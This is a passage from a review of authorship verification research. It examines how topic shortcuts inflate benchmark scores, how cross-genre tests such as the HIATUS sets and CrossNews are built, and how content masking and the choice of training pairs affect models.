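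The controlled set gave more consistent rankings. The researchers ranked five models on ten test splits, and the average correlation between splits was 0.92, compared with 0.86 for the random sets. On the random sets, the choice of fandoms alone changed which of two simple methods ranked higher, so a developer who used only one such set could pick the wrong model.

### Names as a shortcut

Brad, Manolache and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Authorship Verification Experimental Setups*, split the PAN data in several ways to separate the effects of new authors and new fandoms. A BERT model's average score on four measures, including F1 and AUC, was 95.6 when the test authors and fandoms had all appeared in training, 91.6 when the fandoms were new, 90.2 when the authors were new and 88.7 when both were. New fandoms alone lowered the score by only four points, but this is not reassuring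 because a new fandom does not reliably remove the topical clue.

The researchers then used integrated gradients, a technique that estimates how much each word contributed to a prediction. For the model trained and tested on familiar fandoms, character names such as Serena and Russell were among the most important words. These names were less important for the model whose training and test fandoms were different. These observations come from a few example passages, so they are only suggestive on their own.

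Retraining a model without names provides firmer evidence. Brad and colleagues replaced each name with its type, so that "Wolverine" became "person", and retrained the model. Its score on the hardest PAN split rose from 81.7 to 83.1. On DarkReddit, a set of 1,026 samples from a forum about the darknet, it rose from 67.0 to 72.6. The names had therefore hurt its performance, especially on texts far from fan fiction. DarkReddit is small and comes from a single forum, so the size of the gain may not carry over to other material.

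### Checking a benchmark with word matching

A benchmark's creators can run such a check before anyone trains a model on it. Kulumba and colleagues did so for HALvest-Contrastive, their benchmark of academic passages drawn from the open-access repository HAL. In the unrestricted version, the passage by the query's authors may come from any of their papers, including the query's own paper if they have no other. In the restricted version, which the researchers released, that passage always comes from a different paper than the query.

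They ran BM25 on both versions, at several passage lengths. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Length of each passage | BM25, topics may overlap freely | BM25, always a different paper |
|---|---|---|
| 2 sentences | 68.15% | 60.24% |
| 4 sentences | 79.26% | 68.36% |
| 6 sentences | 85.03% | 73.72% |
| 8 sentences | 89.09% | 78.21% |

Requiring a different paper lowers BM25's accuracy by 8 to 11 points at every passage length. Kulumba and colleagues describe this as a collapse of the lexical baseline, but BM25 does almost as well with eight sentences on the restricted version as it did with four on the unrestricted one. The restriction weakens the shortcut but doesn't remove it, and longer passages make up for much of the loss. Researchers who publish several papers tend to stay within a specialism, so two papers by the same people will often share technical terms that another paper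 in the discipline lacks.

A trained RoBERTa model was right 88.07% of the time on the restricted four-sentence passages, about 20 points more than BM25. Style could account for much of that margin, but so could similarities of topic that don't depend on exact words. Trained models do still seem to use subject matter as a cue. Kulumba and colleagues examined the errors of one of their stronger models, which compares passages in small groups of tokens. Of the wrong passages it ranked highly, 61% came from the query's discipline, whereas 20% of random pairs shared a discipline. Disciplines also have their own conventions of style, so these errors are not purely topical. The labels are somewhat uncertain too, because about half of the items have several authors, and different members of a team may have written the two matching passages.

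Word matching alone fails on HRS1 and HRS2, so they are much better tests of whether a model can recognise a writer who has changed subject.

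## What do cross-genre tests reveal?

HRS1 and HRS2 are among the few collections in which the same people wrote in more than one genre. Such collections are hard to build because people often use different names on a forum, in a newspaper and on social media. Taking forum posts from one website and reviews from another is much easier, but then the writers change along with the genre, and a test on those texts cannot separate the two effects.

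### Why the same people must write in every genre

Ma, Le and colleagues (2025) argue in *CROSSNEWS* that earlier studies of how well models transfer between genres may confuse differences between genres with differences between the groups of writers. Suppose a model recognises 80% of the writers on a forum and 60% of those on a review site. Reviews may reveal less about their authors than forum posts do, but these reviewers may also be more alike than the forum's users, or each may have written less.

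Mixing genres in one collection also makes genre a clue to authorship, just as topic is, unless every candidate writes equally often in every genre. If one candidate has written only recipes and the others only news reports, a model can correctly attribute an anonymous recipe without using style at all.

A 2009 study by Goldstein-Stewart and colleagues, which Wang reviews, met this condition. The researchers had 21 students at a US university write in six genres, including emails, essays, blogs and chat, on six set topics. Each student wrote one text for every combination of genre and topic, which gave 36 texts per student and 756 in all.

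When the researchers trained a classifier on five topics and tested it on the sixth, it identified the right student for 94% of the texts. When they trained it on five genres and tested it on the sixth, it was right for 82%, which means it made three times as many errors. Guessing would be right about 5% of the time. Both experiments used the same 21 students, with 30 training texts and six test texts for each, so neither the people nor the number of texts can explain the difference.

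Content may still account for some of the 82%. Even when the test genre was new, the training data contained each student's texts on the same topics, and a student who took one side in an essay probably took the same side in a chat. The students also wrote these texts on assignment, which few people do in the situations where an analyst would need such a classifier. Later research adds less independent evidence than it seems to, because three of the most cited studies on changes of topic used this same corpus.

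### How the HIATUS collections work

The HIATUS Research Sets apply the same principle to a search among thousands of candidates. They come from a programme of IARPA, a US government agency that funds intelligence research. IARPA collected background documents from the web, such as guides from the site Instructables, and had recruited authors write foreground documents that closely imitate them.

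| Collection | Genre | Documents by recruited authors | Documents from the web |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRS1 | Board game reviews | 212 | 2,432 |
| HRS1 | Citizen journalism | 140 | 5,453 |
| HRS1 | Instructions | 133 | 8,534 |
| HRS1 | Literature forums | 199 | 9,641 |
| HRS1 | Science and technology forums | 171 | 11,024 |
| HRS2 | Posts on pets | 112 | 1,298 |
| HRS2 | Personal stories | 138 | 1,542 |
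| HRS2 | Product reviews | 121 | 0 |
| HRS2 | Obituaries | 132 | 3,625 |
| HRS2 | Film reviews | 128 | 4,377 |

HRS1 has 114 recruited authors and a median document length of 581 words, while HRS2 has 37 authors and a median of 206 words. According to Wang, every recruited author in HRS1 wrote in all five genres, but Fincke and Boschee (2024), in *Separating Style from Substance*, say only that each wrote in more than one genre.

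To build a test, Agarwal and colleagues sampled the recruited authors and picked one genre at random for each. An author's texts in that genre became queries, and their texts in the other genres became needles. Most of the distractors came from the web documents. Each draw produced only 104 to 129 queries for HRS1 and 72 to 76 for HRS2, so the researchers averaged the scores over four draws. A few unusual writers could still shift the HRS2 results noticeably.

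One possible weakness of the design is that all the needles are commissioned texts, while nearly all the distractors come from the web. A model that could tell commissioned writing from ordinary web writing could narrow tens of thousands of plausible candidates to a few hundred. The needles imitate the web texts, which should make them hard to tell apart but may not remove every difference.

### When matching by topic is worse than guessing

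Agarwal and colleagues tested the ordinary search methods BM25 and SBERT alongside LUAR, the network trained to match Reddit users. The first row below gives estimated scores for a random ordering, assuming that each recruited author's texts are spread evenly over five genres. That gives about six needles per query in HRS1 and 14 in HRS2. Success@100 works like Success@8 but counts the top 100 candidates.

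| Method | HRS1, Success@8 | HRS1, Success@100 | HRS2, Success@8 | HRS2, Success@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order (estimate) | 0.1% | 2% | 1.5% | 17% |
| BM25 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.7% |
| SBERT | 0.2% | 3.1% | 0.7% | 3.4% |
| LUAR | 7.2% | 25.3% | 18.2% | 49.5% |

The Success@8 scores on HRS1 cannot distinguish BM25 from guessing, because a random order would probably succeed for at most one of the 464 queries. The top 100 is more informative, since a random order should succeed there for about eight HRS1 queries and BM25 succeeded for none. On HRS2, BM25 and SBERT both did far worse than the estimate for a random order. Only SBERT on HRS1 matched or slightly exceeded the random estimate.

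Topic matching can fall below chance because the pool contains so many texts by other authors that resemble the query. The web collection contains thousands of guides similar to the instructions on making a curtain tie-back. If a topic matcher ranks just 100 of them above the author's earthquake report and other needles, no needle can reach the top 100. A random order would not systematically rank the needles lower. HRS2 has no web documents among its product reviews, so queries from that genre have fewer lookalikes, which may partly explain why BM25 did not fall to zero there.

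LUAR scores 7.2% on HRS1, roughly 50 times the estimate for guessing. When resemblance to the query counts against a candidate, a model could improve its score by ranking similar candidates lower, but even removing all 8,534 web instructions from the pool would improve the odds of a random guess by only about a third. LUAR must therefore recognise something that authors carry from one genre to another.

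LUAR scores higher on HRS2 than on HRS1, but so would guessing, because HRS2 has fewer candidates per draw (about 7,400, compared with about 33,000) and more needles per query. Relative to guessing, LUAR does worse on HRS2, where its score is about 12 times the estimated chance score.

Fincke and Boschee measured the effect of changing genre more directly. They trained a simplified version of LUAR on texts from eight sources and tested it on HRS1. Its average Success@8 was 57.0% when the needles came from the query's genre and 22.5% when they came from other genres. The score fell for every query genre, by 23 to 49 percentage points. The recruited authors and the model were the same in both tests, so this fall is much better evidence of a genre effect than a comparison between two websites.

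### Articles and tweets by the same journalists

HRS authors wrote for a research programme, but Ma and colleagues built their CrossNews benchmark from articles and tweets that journalists had already published. For the training data, they used Wikidata, a public database, to link 2,260 journalists to their Twitter accounts automatically. A manual check of 300 journalists suggested that the method was right 93.6% of the time. For the test data, they identified by hand the accounts of 500 other journalists, who wrote for the *New York Times*, the *Guardian* or the *Times of India*, and collected 100 articles and 100 tweets from each journalist.

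The verification test has three kinds of pair: two articles, two tweets, or one of each. Since a single tweet contains little evidence, the researchers joined tweets until each text had at least 500 characters. Half of the pairs have the same author, so guessing gives an accuracy of 50%.

| Method | Accuracy, two articles | Accuracy, two tweets | Accuracy, article and tweet | F1, article and tweet |
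|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier using short sequences | 69.5% | 69.4% | 55.8% | 0.62 |
| LUAR | 73.7% | 72.9% | 67.8% | 0.67 |
| Prompted LLaMA-3 70B | 76.1% | 84.9% | 58.9% | 0.37 |
| SELMA | 85.8% | 66.1% | 78.5% | 0.80 |

The classifier counts short sequences of characters, words and parts of speech. For each test, the researchers trained it and LUAR on the same kind of pair that the test used. LLaMA-3 70B is a general language model that the researchers did not train for the task, but only prompted with a list of stylistic features to consider. SELMA, the researchers' own method, uses a general text-embedding model with an instruction to retrieve stylistically similar text.

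The prompted model's F1 fell from 0.79 on pairs of tweets to 0.37 on mixed pairs. Kiefer, Balthes and colleagues (2026) give the lower score as 0.40 in *When Writing Style Drifts*, and report 0.87 for a newer language model they trained on mixed pairs. The prompted model's accuracy of 58.9% shows that it had some information about authorship, but its low F1 means it accepted only a minority of the true matches. It seems to have treated differences between articles and tweets as differences between authors.

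The wording of the prompt also mattered. The same model had an F1 of 0.59 on mixed pairs with a different prompt about linguistic style, but only 0.06 with a prompt that simply asked for a true-or-false answer. The collapse therefore reflects the model's threshold for labeling a pair "same" or "different", as well as how much it can detect.

CrossNews also tests attribution among the 500 journalists, with 30 known texts for each. The sequence classifier named the right journalist for 61.4% of articles when the known texts were also articles. Its accuracy fell to 8.1% for tweets when the known texts were articles, and to 3.5% for articles when the known texts were tweets. Random guessing would be right 0.2% of the time. The features it relied on in the verification test help explain the drop. For tweets, they included the # and @ signs, which are rare in articles. For articles, they included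 the words "said" and "trump", the second of which reflects topic.

In CrossNews, texts from different genres can still share a topic. Most test journalists (97.6%) write mainly about one topic, and many probably tweet about it too. The pairing rules do not require a journalist's article and tweets to differ in subject, so a model can still gain from matching subjects. SELMA's embedding model was right for 64.3% of mixed pairs even without the instruction about style. Topic may have helped, though such a model also represents some style. HRS controls for topic more strictly, because a search by topic fails almost completely there.

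### Wikipedia, speech and ten languages

The collections discussed so far are all in English. *The Million Authors Corpus* (Israeli, Liu and colleagues, 2025) links long, continuous passages from Wikipedia edits to the editors who wrote them. The published data, *The Million Authors Corpus (MAC)* (2025), cover 60 languages. The researchers were concerned that a verification method tested in a single domain can appear to work while relying on topic. Kiefer and colleagues list this study among several that found substantial performance losses when the domain changed. The corpus makes cross-domain tests possible in many languages, but all its texts come from Wikipedia, where editors may return repeatedly to the same subjects.

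PAN's 2023 competition moved further from ordinary writing by including speech. Bevendorff (2023) describes the task as comparing written language, such as essays and emails, with spoken language from interviews and speech transcripts. PAN's *Authorship Verification 2023* (2023) specifies that the two texts in every pair are of different types. The material came from only 112 people, all young native speakers of English.

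According to Wang, one system had an overall score of 0.888 on pairs of an essay and an email but 0.535 on pairs of an interview and an email. The organisers found an overlap between the training and test data for the essay and email pairs, so 0.888 is probably too high and the true effect of speech is probably smaller than this gap. The low score for speech has some independent support, since another system had an AUC of only 0.53 on the official test. Transcribers choose the punctuation in a transcript, so a punctuation habit that might identify someone's emails may be missing from their interviews.

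*AuthBench* (Huang, Zhang and Cardie, 2026) is the broadest test, with 428,150 documents by 153,825 people in ten languages and 66 narrowly defined genres. It compares 50 systems, none of them trained on the benchmark. The best, a multilingual embedding model, ranked a text by the right author in the top five of 21,808 candidates for 25.8% of queries.

That low figure does not measure how much performance drops when the genre changes. Huang and colleagues balanced their collection by language, genre and length, but do not mention requiring a query and its match to come from different genres. A simple method that compares short sequences of characters scored 19.7%, about three quarters of the best result, so matching texts in AuthBench must often share spelling or vocabulary, which needles and queries in HRS seldom do. The best score in each genre ranged from 83.8% for research papers to 8.8%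 for media reviews. Shared topics may explain some of the success with research papers, as with the HALvest passages.

AuthBench also shows how much a score depends on the task. The best verification model had an AUC of 0.968 but placed a match in the top five for only 24.7% of queries. These results are compatible because an AUC of 0.968 means that a non-matching pair outscores a matching one 3.2% of the time, and 3.2% of the candidate pool is about 700 documents. Many non-matching pairs are also easy to reject, because the pool mixes languages and genres.

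### Why scores fall when the genre changes

A model that relies on topic should do worse on a cross-genre test, but a model that relies entirely on style might too, so a lower score alone does not identify the cause. Researchers need other comparisons to narrow down the possibilities.

CrossNews contains evidence for the topical shortcut. Ma and colleagues compared pairs on any topic with pairs in which both texts were about global politics. On tweet pairs, the prompted model's accuracy fell 19 points with this restriction, from 84.9% to 65.9%. Its accuracy on mixed-genre pairs was 58.9%, 26 points below the any-topic tweet pairs, so most of the drop that seemed to come from changing genre also appeared when only the topic was restricted. This comparison is rough because the two sets of tweets came from different groups of 75 journalists. For articles, the same restriction lowered accuracy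 only from 76.1% to 72.3%, which leaves most of the drop from article pairs to mixed-genre pairs unexplained.

People also write differently in different genres. Wang describes a study of nine authors who wrote in both classical and vernacular Chinese. Classifiers based on characters and grammatical words performed well within either form, but were near chance when trained on classical texts and tested on vernacular ones. They may have learned real habits that the writers did not carry over into the vernacular.

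Linguists disagree about what those habits are. One view is that each person has an individual version of the language, parts of which should persist across situations. Wang attributes another view to the linguist Jack Grieve, that methods of this kind detect the slightly different registers people choose in a given situation. In Grieve's example, one columnist at a newspaper favoured narrative about past events and another at the same paper favoured exposition. That difference could reliably identify their columns but be useless for identifying their text messages. If Grieve is right, a model could use no topical information and still fail across genres.

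Kiefer and colleagues measured more than 4,000 features of style in German forum posts, reviews and fan fiction by the same people. They compared how much each feature varied within one person's writing across genres with how much it varied between people. For 80% of the features, the variation between people was larger. But when the researchers plotted all the features together, the texts grouped mainly by genre rather than by author.

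If another system scores higher on the same test, real changes of style can't fully explain a low score. In a comparison by Agarwal and colleagues, Fincke and Boschee's system, SADIRI, scored 26.0% on HRS1, while LUAR scored 7.2%. The texts must therefore have contained evidence of authorship that LUAR missed. The remaining failures are harder to interpret because nobody knows the highest score the texts allow.

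Short texts can also lower scores, and genres such as tweets and reviews tend to be short. In a study that Wang cites, cutting texts to 250 characters reduced one verification method's score from 0.970 to 0.727. In AuthBench, a LLaMA model's success rate was 13.5% on texts of at most ten tokens and 54.3% on texts of more than 500. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that length, genre and language are not independent in their data, so part of an apparent genre effect may come from length. A model's design can have a similar effect. LUAR was built to combine 32-token excerpts from many documents by one author, and Agarwal and colleagues cite its truncated input as one reason for its low HRS scores.

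To check the effect of length, Kiefer and colleagues cut or extended every text to 500 words and used equal amounts of training data for each genre. Reviews remained easier to verify than stories and forum posts, so length did not account for the difference between genres. Length is also unlikely to explain the fall from 57.0% to 22.5% that Fincke and Boschee found, because HRS1 has no short documents and their model used only the first 512 tokens, which gave it a similar amount of text in every genre.

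## Does hiding the topic words help?

If a model matches authors partly by subject, the most direct remedy is content masking, which hides topic words before the model processes the text. Masking has raised accuracy in some experiments and lowered it in others, depending on which words it hides, the kind of model, and whether the authors in the test actually change topic.

### Three ways to mask a sentence

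Text distortion, a method by Efstathios Stamatatos, keeps punctuation and the most frequent English words. It replaces each remaining word with an asterisk and each number with a hash sign. Developers have to choose how many words to keep. In *POSNoise*, Halvani and Graner (2020) chose 170, because grammatical words on the list outnumber topical ones by the widest margin at that length.

Their own method, POSNoise, selects words by grammar instead of frequency:

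1. A program labels each word with its part of speech.
2. It keeps everything on a fixed list of function words, contractions, all-purpose verbs such as "get" and "take", and linking phrases such as "in contrast".
3. It replaces the remaining nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with a symbol for their type, and does the same with names and figures.

Punctuation and interjections such as "hmm" stay. So do written-out numbers, since a choice between "one hundred" and "one-hundred" may be a habit.

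*Leveraging Multilingual Training for Authorship Representation* introduced probabilistic content masking. It treats the most frequent tokens in the training data as function words and hides a random selection of the others. The selection changes during training, so a word hidden on one pass can appear on the next. Only frequency and chance determine which tokens are hidden, although Wang calls this a learned mask. The researchers chose a masking rate of 20% after trying several. They wanted a method that needs no grammatical software because they were training on 36 languages.

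| Version | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Original | `Regarding the lexicon, the model allows for clusters.` |
| Text distortion | `* the *, the * * for *.` |
| POSNoise | `Regarding the #, the # Ø for #.` |
| Probabilistic masking | `Regarding the lexicon, the model allows for ____.` |

The first three versions come from Halvani and Graner. The last is only an illustration, and another pass might hide "lexicon" instead. POSNoise keeps the opening word "Regarding", which could be a habit of the writer, and marks where the nouns (#) and the verb (Ø) stood.

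Some information about the topic survives masking. Halvani and Graner trained a simple classifier to sort texts by topic in three public datasets. Masking with POSNoise lowered its accuracy by up to about 35 percentage points. But a classifier that used only function words, which also vary with topic, chose the right topic for 56%, 35% and 70% of the texts in the three datasets.

The researchers also let text distortion keep more words, up to 1,000. Authorship verification generally became more accurate, but so did the topic classifier. A developer who adjusts a mask to get the best score on ordinary test data may therefore just be letting topic information back in.

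### Older methods often gain when the topic changes

Stamatatos (2017) tested text distortion on the *Guardian* corpus. According to Wang, distortion raised accuracy from 66.2% to 75.1% when the topic changed and from 39.4% to 58.9% when the genre changed. On a news collection with a single topic, it lowered accuracy from 80.6% to 78.2%. One would expect this pattern if the hidden words were useful only while authors kept to their subjects.

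Removing rare features can have a similar effect without a mask. In a 2018 study by Markov and colleagues that Wang reviews, a classifier used counts of three-character sequences in the *Guardian* articles. Its cross-topic accuracy rose from 64.3% to 73.2% when the researchers discarded every sequence that occurred fewer than 200 times, leaving 341 sequences.

Sundararajan and Woodard (2018), in *What constitutes "style" in authorship attribution?*, hid one class of word at a time. Their compression method builds a model of each author's writing that predicts each character from the ones before it, then attributes a text to the author whose model predicts it best. For the cross-genre test, they trained on opinion articles by 13 *Guardian* writers and tested on book reviews by the same writers. They also tried the method on posts and reviews by 674 users of the film site IMDb, with no change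 of domain between training and testing.

| Words hidden | *Guardian*, new topic | *Guardian*, new genre | IMDb, same domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.4% | 69.8% | 64.8% |
| All proper nouns | 80.3% | 82.6% | 58.4% |
| All common nouns | 69.1% | 71.4% | 50.5% |
| Topical common nouns only | 73.1% | 73.0% | 62.3% |
| All verbs except function words | 67.3% | 74.6% | 63.0% |

Hiding proper nouns helped a lot in both *Guardian* tests. Hiding all common nouns made almost no difference, and the rise from 69.8% to 71.4% may amount to a single book review, since the cross-genre percentages are close to what a test set of 63 texts would produce. Hiding only the topical common nouns did slightly better. Sundararajan and Woodard identified these with a statistical technique that groups words by how often they occur together. It left visible nouns such as "fact", "point" and "moment", which a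 columnist can use on almost any subject. The gain of about three points is probably slightly overstated, because they report the best of several settings.

On IMDb, every mask lowered accuracy, and hiding common nouns reduced it by 14 points. A reviewer who often reviews the same kind of film is easier to identify by subject, so this drop does not show that the mask removed style.

Hiding the topic words does not always help older methods, however. Halvani and Graner applied six verification methods to seven collections of English texts, and they emphasise that POSNoise was more accurate than text distortion in 34 of the 42 comparisons. But compared with leaving the text unmasked, POSNoise lowered accuracy in at least 23 cases and raised it in at least 16. It raised accuracy in 11 of 14 cases for the two methods that compare frequent words, but lowered it in at least 20 of 28 for the four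 that compare character sequences.

Topic seems to have mattered here as well. Gains slightly outnumbered losses in the two collections that always combine texts from different forums or subforums. The other five had 19 losses and 10 gains.

### Neural networks often lose

Fincke and Boschee trained their simplified version of LUAR on eight sources, once with ordinary text and once with every content word replaced by a token for its part of speech. On HRS1, masking lowered the average cross-genre Success@8 from 22.5% to 19.9%. When query and needle came from the same genre, Success@8 fell from 57.0% to 45.9%. The gap between the two scores narrowed only because the same-genre score fell further.

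Results varied considerably around the averages. Masking raised the score from 22.9% to 26.8% for cross-genre queries from literature forums, but lowered it from 18.9% to 8.5% for news queries. Fincke and Boschee got better results by selecting the training pairs and leaving the text unmasked.

*Leveraging Multilingual Training for Authorship Representation* compares three masks on English texts, using the neural network RoBERTa. The measure is recall at 8, which here equals Success@8 because each query has exactly one match.

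| Mask during training | Sources used in training | New sources |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.60% | 14.64% |
| Everything except common function words | 10.34% | 7.88% |
| Proper nouns | 19.14% | 12.97% |
| Probabilistic | 24.66% | 16.24% |

Hiding proper nouns made this network perform worse, although it had raised the compression method's accuracy by about 10 and 13 points in the two *Guardian* tests. The network learned from masked texts but then had to compare unmasked ones, and the researchers suspect that this mismatch caused the drop. Sundararajan and Woodard avoided the mismatch by masking all their texts. Random masking at a low rate also reduces it, because most of each training text stays unchanged.

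The gain of about two points from probabilistic masking may have little to do with topic. A random mask produces a slightly different version of each text every time it is applied, which is much like adding training data. Isolating the effect of hiding content would require a comparison with a mask that hides any word at random. The test was also not designed around writers who change genre, and in most cases both texts by an author probably came from the same source. The test therefore gives weaker evidence than HRS1 about whether a mask removes the topical shortcut.

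### Content words also reflect a writer's choices

Masking content words removes some of the evidence of authorship. In an example from Wang, one person expresses approval with "great", another with "good" and a third with "terrific", whatever the topic. Masking all adjectives hides this preference. A word such as "cat" is tied to its topic, because its alternatives are also about cats.

Wang reports that Zhu and Jurgens (2021) trained a RoBERTa network to verify the authorship of Amazon reviews. Its F1 was 0.831 with the full text, 0.786 with every content word masked, and 0.795 with only the content words. Either part alone was almost as useful as the full text, so the two must contain much of the same information about who wrote a review.

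These differences are small, and the useful range of F1 is narrow. If half the pairs were true matches, accepting every pair would already give an F1 of 0.667. The experiment also does not show why content words worked so well. Reviewers may have repeatedly bought the same kinds of product or had favourite adjectives.

Masking helps when removing misleading topical clues matters more than losing informative word choices, which depends on the data. Wang and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Sari and colleagues in which content features suited collections with widely varying topics, while stylistic features were most useful where topics varied less. None of those collections had more than 62 authors.

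Many of the results suggest that masking suits methods that count words or characters and harms neural networks, but there are exceptions on both sides. POSNoise usually harmed the methods based on character sequences, and the BERT model that Brad and colleagues retrained without names improved. They replaced names with ordinary words such as "person", which BERT already represented. Fincke and Boschee instead added new tokens to RoBERTa's vocabulary, and the network had to learn what these meant during authorship training. That difference could matter as much as the choice of words to hide.

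### The register objection

Content masking assumes that a program can remove a text's topic and leave its style. Jack Grieve (2023) accepts that stylometry, the statistical study of writing style, can identify authors, but disputes what it measures. His account of style, in which each writer uses a slightly different register, gives reason to doubt that topic and style can be separated this way.

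Sociolinguists who study variation compare how often people choose a form with how often they could have chosen it. Stylometric methods usually measure the form's frequency in the whole text. A text may then have many past-tense verbs because it is a narrative, and their frequency doesn't show whether the writer prefers one way of making the same point over another.

The two columnists in Grieve's example differed in how much they narrated, and Wang notes that function words alone were enough to tell them apart. POSNoise keeps function words, so their masked texts would still show this difference, which may not carry over to another genre.

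Phrases that look personal can mislead analysts in the same way. Mollin (2009), also discussed by Wang, searched three million words for expressions characteristic of Tony Blair. Most of the candidates were typical of the register rather than of Blair himself, so Mollin filtered them by register and by whether Blair preferred them to their synonyms.

Controlled designs give a partial answer because each holds some circumstances constant. The HIATUS collections contain writing by the same people across genres. Wegmann and colleagues compared different authors in the same conversation, and the Bible experiment compared different wordings of the same content. In another study that Wang cites, Barlow and Nini (2025) had 18 writers summarise the same source text twice. The writers still differed, mainly in how they combined many common grammatical constructions, and subject matter cannot explain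 those differences.

Grieve's account is compatible with these results, since two people may use slightly different registers even for the same task, and someone who likes to narrate may do so in several genres. Wang proposes testing one model on all three kinds of controlled data to see which differences persist when register, topic and content are held constant in turn. For attribution, whether a difference persists matters more than whether linguists assign it to the person or to the register.

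### The missing experiment

None of the studies that Wang reviews tests every combination of mask and model type on one corpus. Such an experiment would need texts by authors who change topic, at least two masks, and both a frequency-based method and a contrastively trained network. If hiding names helped both models and hiding all content words harmed both, the conflicting results would come mainly from the choice of mask. If the same mask helped one model and harmed the other, the type of model would be the better explanation. Masking only the training texts, and then the test texts as well, would also show how much of the harm comes from training on masked texts and testing on unmasked ones.

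Halvani and Titze (2026), in *Authorship Verification of Transcribed German-Language Videos*, transcribed 300 videos by 150 speakers about finance, mathematics or do-it-yourself, and ran ten verification methods with and without POSNoise masking. LambdaG, which models a writer's grammar, was the only method that masking made more accurate on all three subjects. Its largest gain was on finance, from 63.3% to 86.7%. Wang reports a similar result from Nini and colleagues (2026), whose grammar-based method improved by 0.5 to 8 percentage points with the same kind of masking on all 12 collections they tried.

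Methods built on transformers, the type of network that includes BERT and RoBERTa, became less accurate as a group with masking, but their results were erratic. The accuracy of one BERT-based method fell from 73.3% to 61.7% on do-it-yourself videos but rose from 66.7% to 75.0% on finance. Each test had only 60 pairs, so these changes amount to seven pairs and five pairs. The networks also had just 40 pairs per subject to learn from, which may have hurt them more than the mask did. POSNoise was the only mask in the study, so the networks might still have gained from one that hid only names.

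## Can the choice of training pairs stop the shortcut?

Developers can also leave the texts unaltered and change which ones the model compares. Same-author pairs usually share a topic far more often than different-author pairs do. Hard positives narrow this gap by making shared topics rarer among same-author pairs, and hard negatives do so by making them more common among different-author pairs.

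Liu and colleagues could remove the imbalance completely in the Bible experiment by giving every translation the same passages. In over 88% of their comparisons, the classifier trained with more overlap transferred better than the one trained with less. Two authors almost never write the same passage, so anyone training a model to match authors can only approximate this balance.

### Different authors in the same conversation

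Wegmann and colleagues used Reddit conversations as a stand-in for shared content. They took posts from 100 of the site's forums and built 210,000 training triples, each with a post, another post by the same author and a post by a different author. Across three versions of the training data, the different author's post came from the same conversation, from the same forum or from anywhere in the sample. The same-author pairs did not change.

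The version with random strangers has the imbalance that produces the shortcut. In about 56% of its same-author pairs, both texts come from the same forum, compared with 1% of its different-author pairs, so a model can do well by recognising what each forum discusses.

The researchers trained RoBERTa on each version and tested every model on all three kinds of pair, with test texts by authors who were not in the training data. The scores are AUCs.

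| Source of different-author pairs in training | Test: same conversation | Test: same forum | Test: anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| No authorship training | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Same conversation | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Same forum | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Anywhere | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.79 |

The model trained on random strangers has the highest score in the table, 0.79, but falls to 0.58 when the strangers come from the same conversation, losing almost three quarters of its margin over chance. The model trained on conversations loses only 0.02. A developer who tested only on random pairs would choose the model that is worst at telling apart people discussing the same topic.

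Forum labels worked about as well as conversation labels in this test. The difference was clearer on STEL-or-Content, where style and content point to different answers. The models in the table chose the right style for 35% of the items after training on conversations, 28% after training on forums and 22% after training on random strangers. Wegmann and colleagues also trained models with a triplet loss. These models had AUCs within 0.02 of those in the table but did better on STEL-or-Content, at 42%, 32% and 24% in the same order. CISR uses the conversation-trained design that scored 42%.

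Part of that advantage might come from a new shortcut. In the conversation data, both texts come from the same conversation in 27% of the same-author pairs and all of the different-author pairs. Shared content is therefore evidence against a match, though CISR's nearly constant AUC suggests that it makes little use of this.

Conversation labels are also limited to text in which people talk to each other, which excludes novels and news reports. Even within a conversation, content can identify people. In an example from Wegmann and colleagues, one person writes "my husband" and another "my wife", so a model could tell them apart without learning anything about style.

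CISR is also poor at finding an author among many candidates. *Leveraging Multilingual Training for Authorship Representation* tested it on two sets of English texts, where it ranked the right author's text in the top eight for 1.5% and 2.8% of queries, compared with 10.4% and 11.8% for LUAR.

These results don't prove that controlling for topic removes the evidence a search needs. Topic can still help LUAR in such tests, and CISR was trained on single Reddit posts with one negative each. Training a model to distinguish one author from one other may prepare it poorly for a search among thousands.

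### Controlling both kinds of pair

Wegmann and colleagues changed only the negatives, but *A stylometric analysis of speaker attribution from speech transcripts* (2025) describes tests that also control the positives. At the hardest level, a matching pair is one speaker in two calls on different topics, and a non-matching pair is the two speakers in one call. A developer could build training data the same way.

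Many developers still choose pairs at random. Kirby (2026), in *Contrastive Learning for Authorship Verification*, sampled authors and their documents randomly and used the other authors in the batch as negatives. The model reached 98.4% accuracy on the PAN 2021 fan-fiction data. Topic also helps on that benchmark, so the score is weak evidence about whether random pairs prevent the shortcut.

*Explainable Authorship Verification in Social Media via Attention-based Similarity Learning* (2019) concentrated training on difficult pairs. It set one distance limit for same-author pairs and a higher one for different-author pairs. A pair already on the right side of its limit had no further effect on training. The pairs that still affected training were mostly texts by one author on different topics or by different authors on the same topic. The method used Amazon product categories to balance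 the data, but many collections have no such labels.

Fincke and Boschee found a way to select both kinds of pair using only the texts and their authors' identities. The training procedure for their retriever, SADIRI, which is built on RoBERTa, has eight steps:

1. Use SBERT to turn each of an author's documents into a vector. Calculate the cosine similarity of every pair, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.
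2. Keep the author's two least similar documents and set the others aside.
3. Drop the author if even those two documents have a similarity above 0.2.
4. Turn all the remaining documents into vectors again, this time with the current version of SADIRI. Before the first round of training, this is RoBERTa without any authorship training.
5. Use k-means, a standard clustering method, to find centres among these vectors, with five centres for each planned batch.
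6. Go round the centres repeatedly. At each one, add the nearest document whose author does not yet belong to a cluster, together with that author's other document.
7. Combine similar clusters into batches of 74 authors and train on each batch with the contrastive loss.
8. After one pass through the data (an epoch), return to step 4. Stop after four epochs.

Step 6 is unusual because only one document per author has to be near the centre. Fincke and Boschee could not fill a batch with 148 similar documents because they had chosen each author's two documents to be dissimilar. Averaging each author's two vectors would not have helped, since the average might represent neither topic. They compare the resulting clusters to a dandelion, with a dense middle and the authors' other documents scattered around it.

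The procedure measures similarity with SBERT when it selects positives and with SADIRI's own vectors when it selects negatives. Each epoch therefore concentrates on the authors whom the model currently confuses. In early experiments, selecting negatives with SBERT worked less well.

Agarwal and colleagues describe a slightly different version, which assigns each author to a single k-means cluster and fills batches with randomly chosen clusters. This detail may not matter much, since Fincke and Boschee tried one to nine clusters per batch and got similar results.

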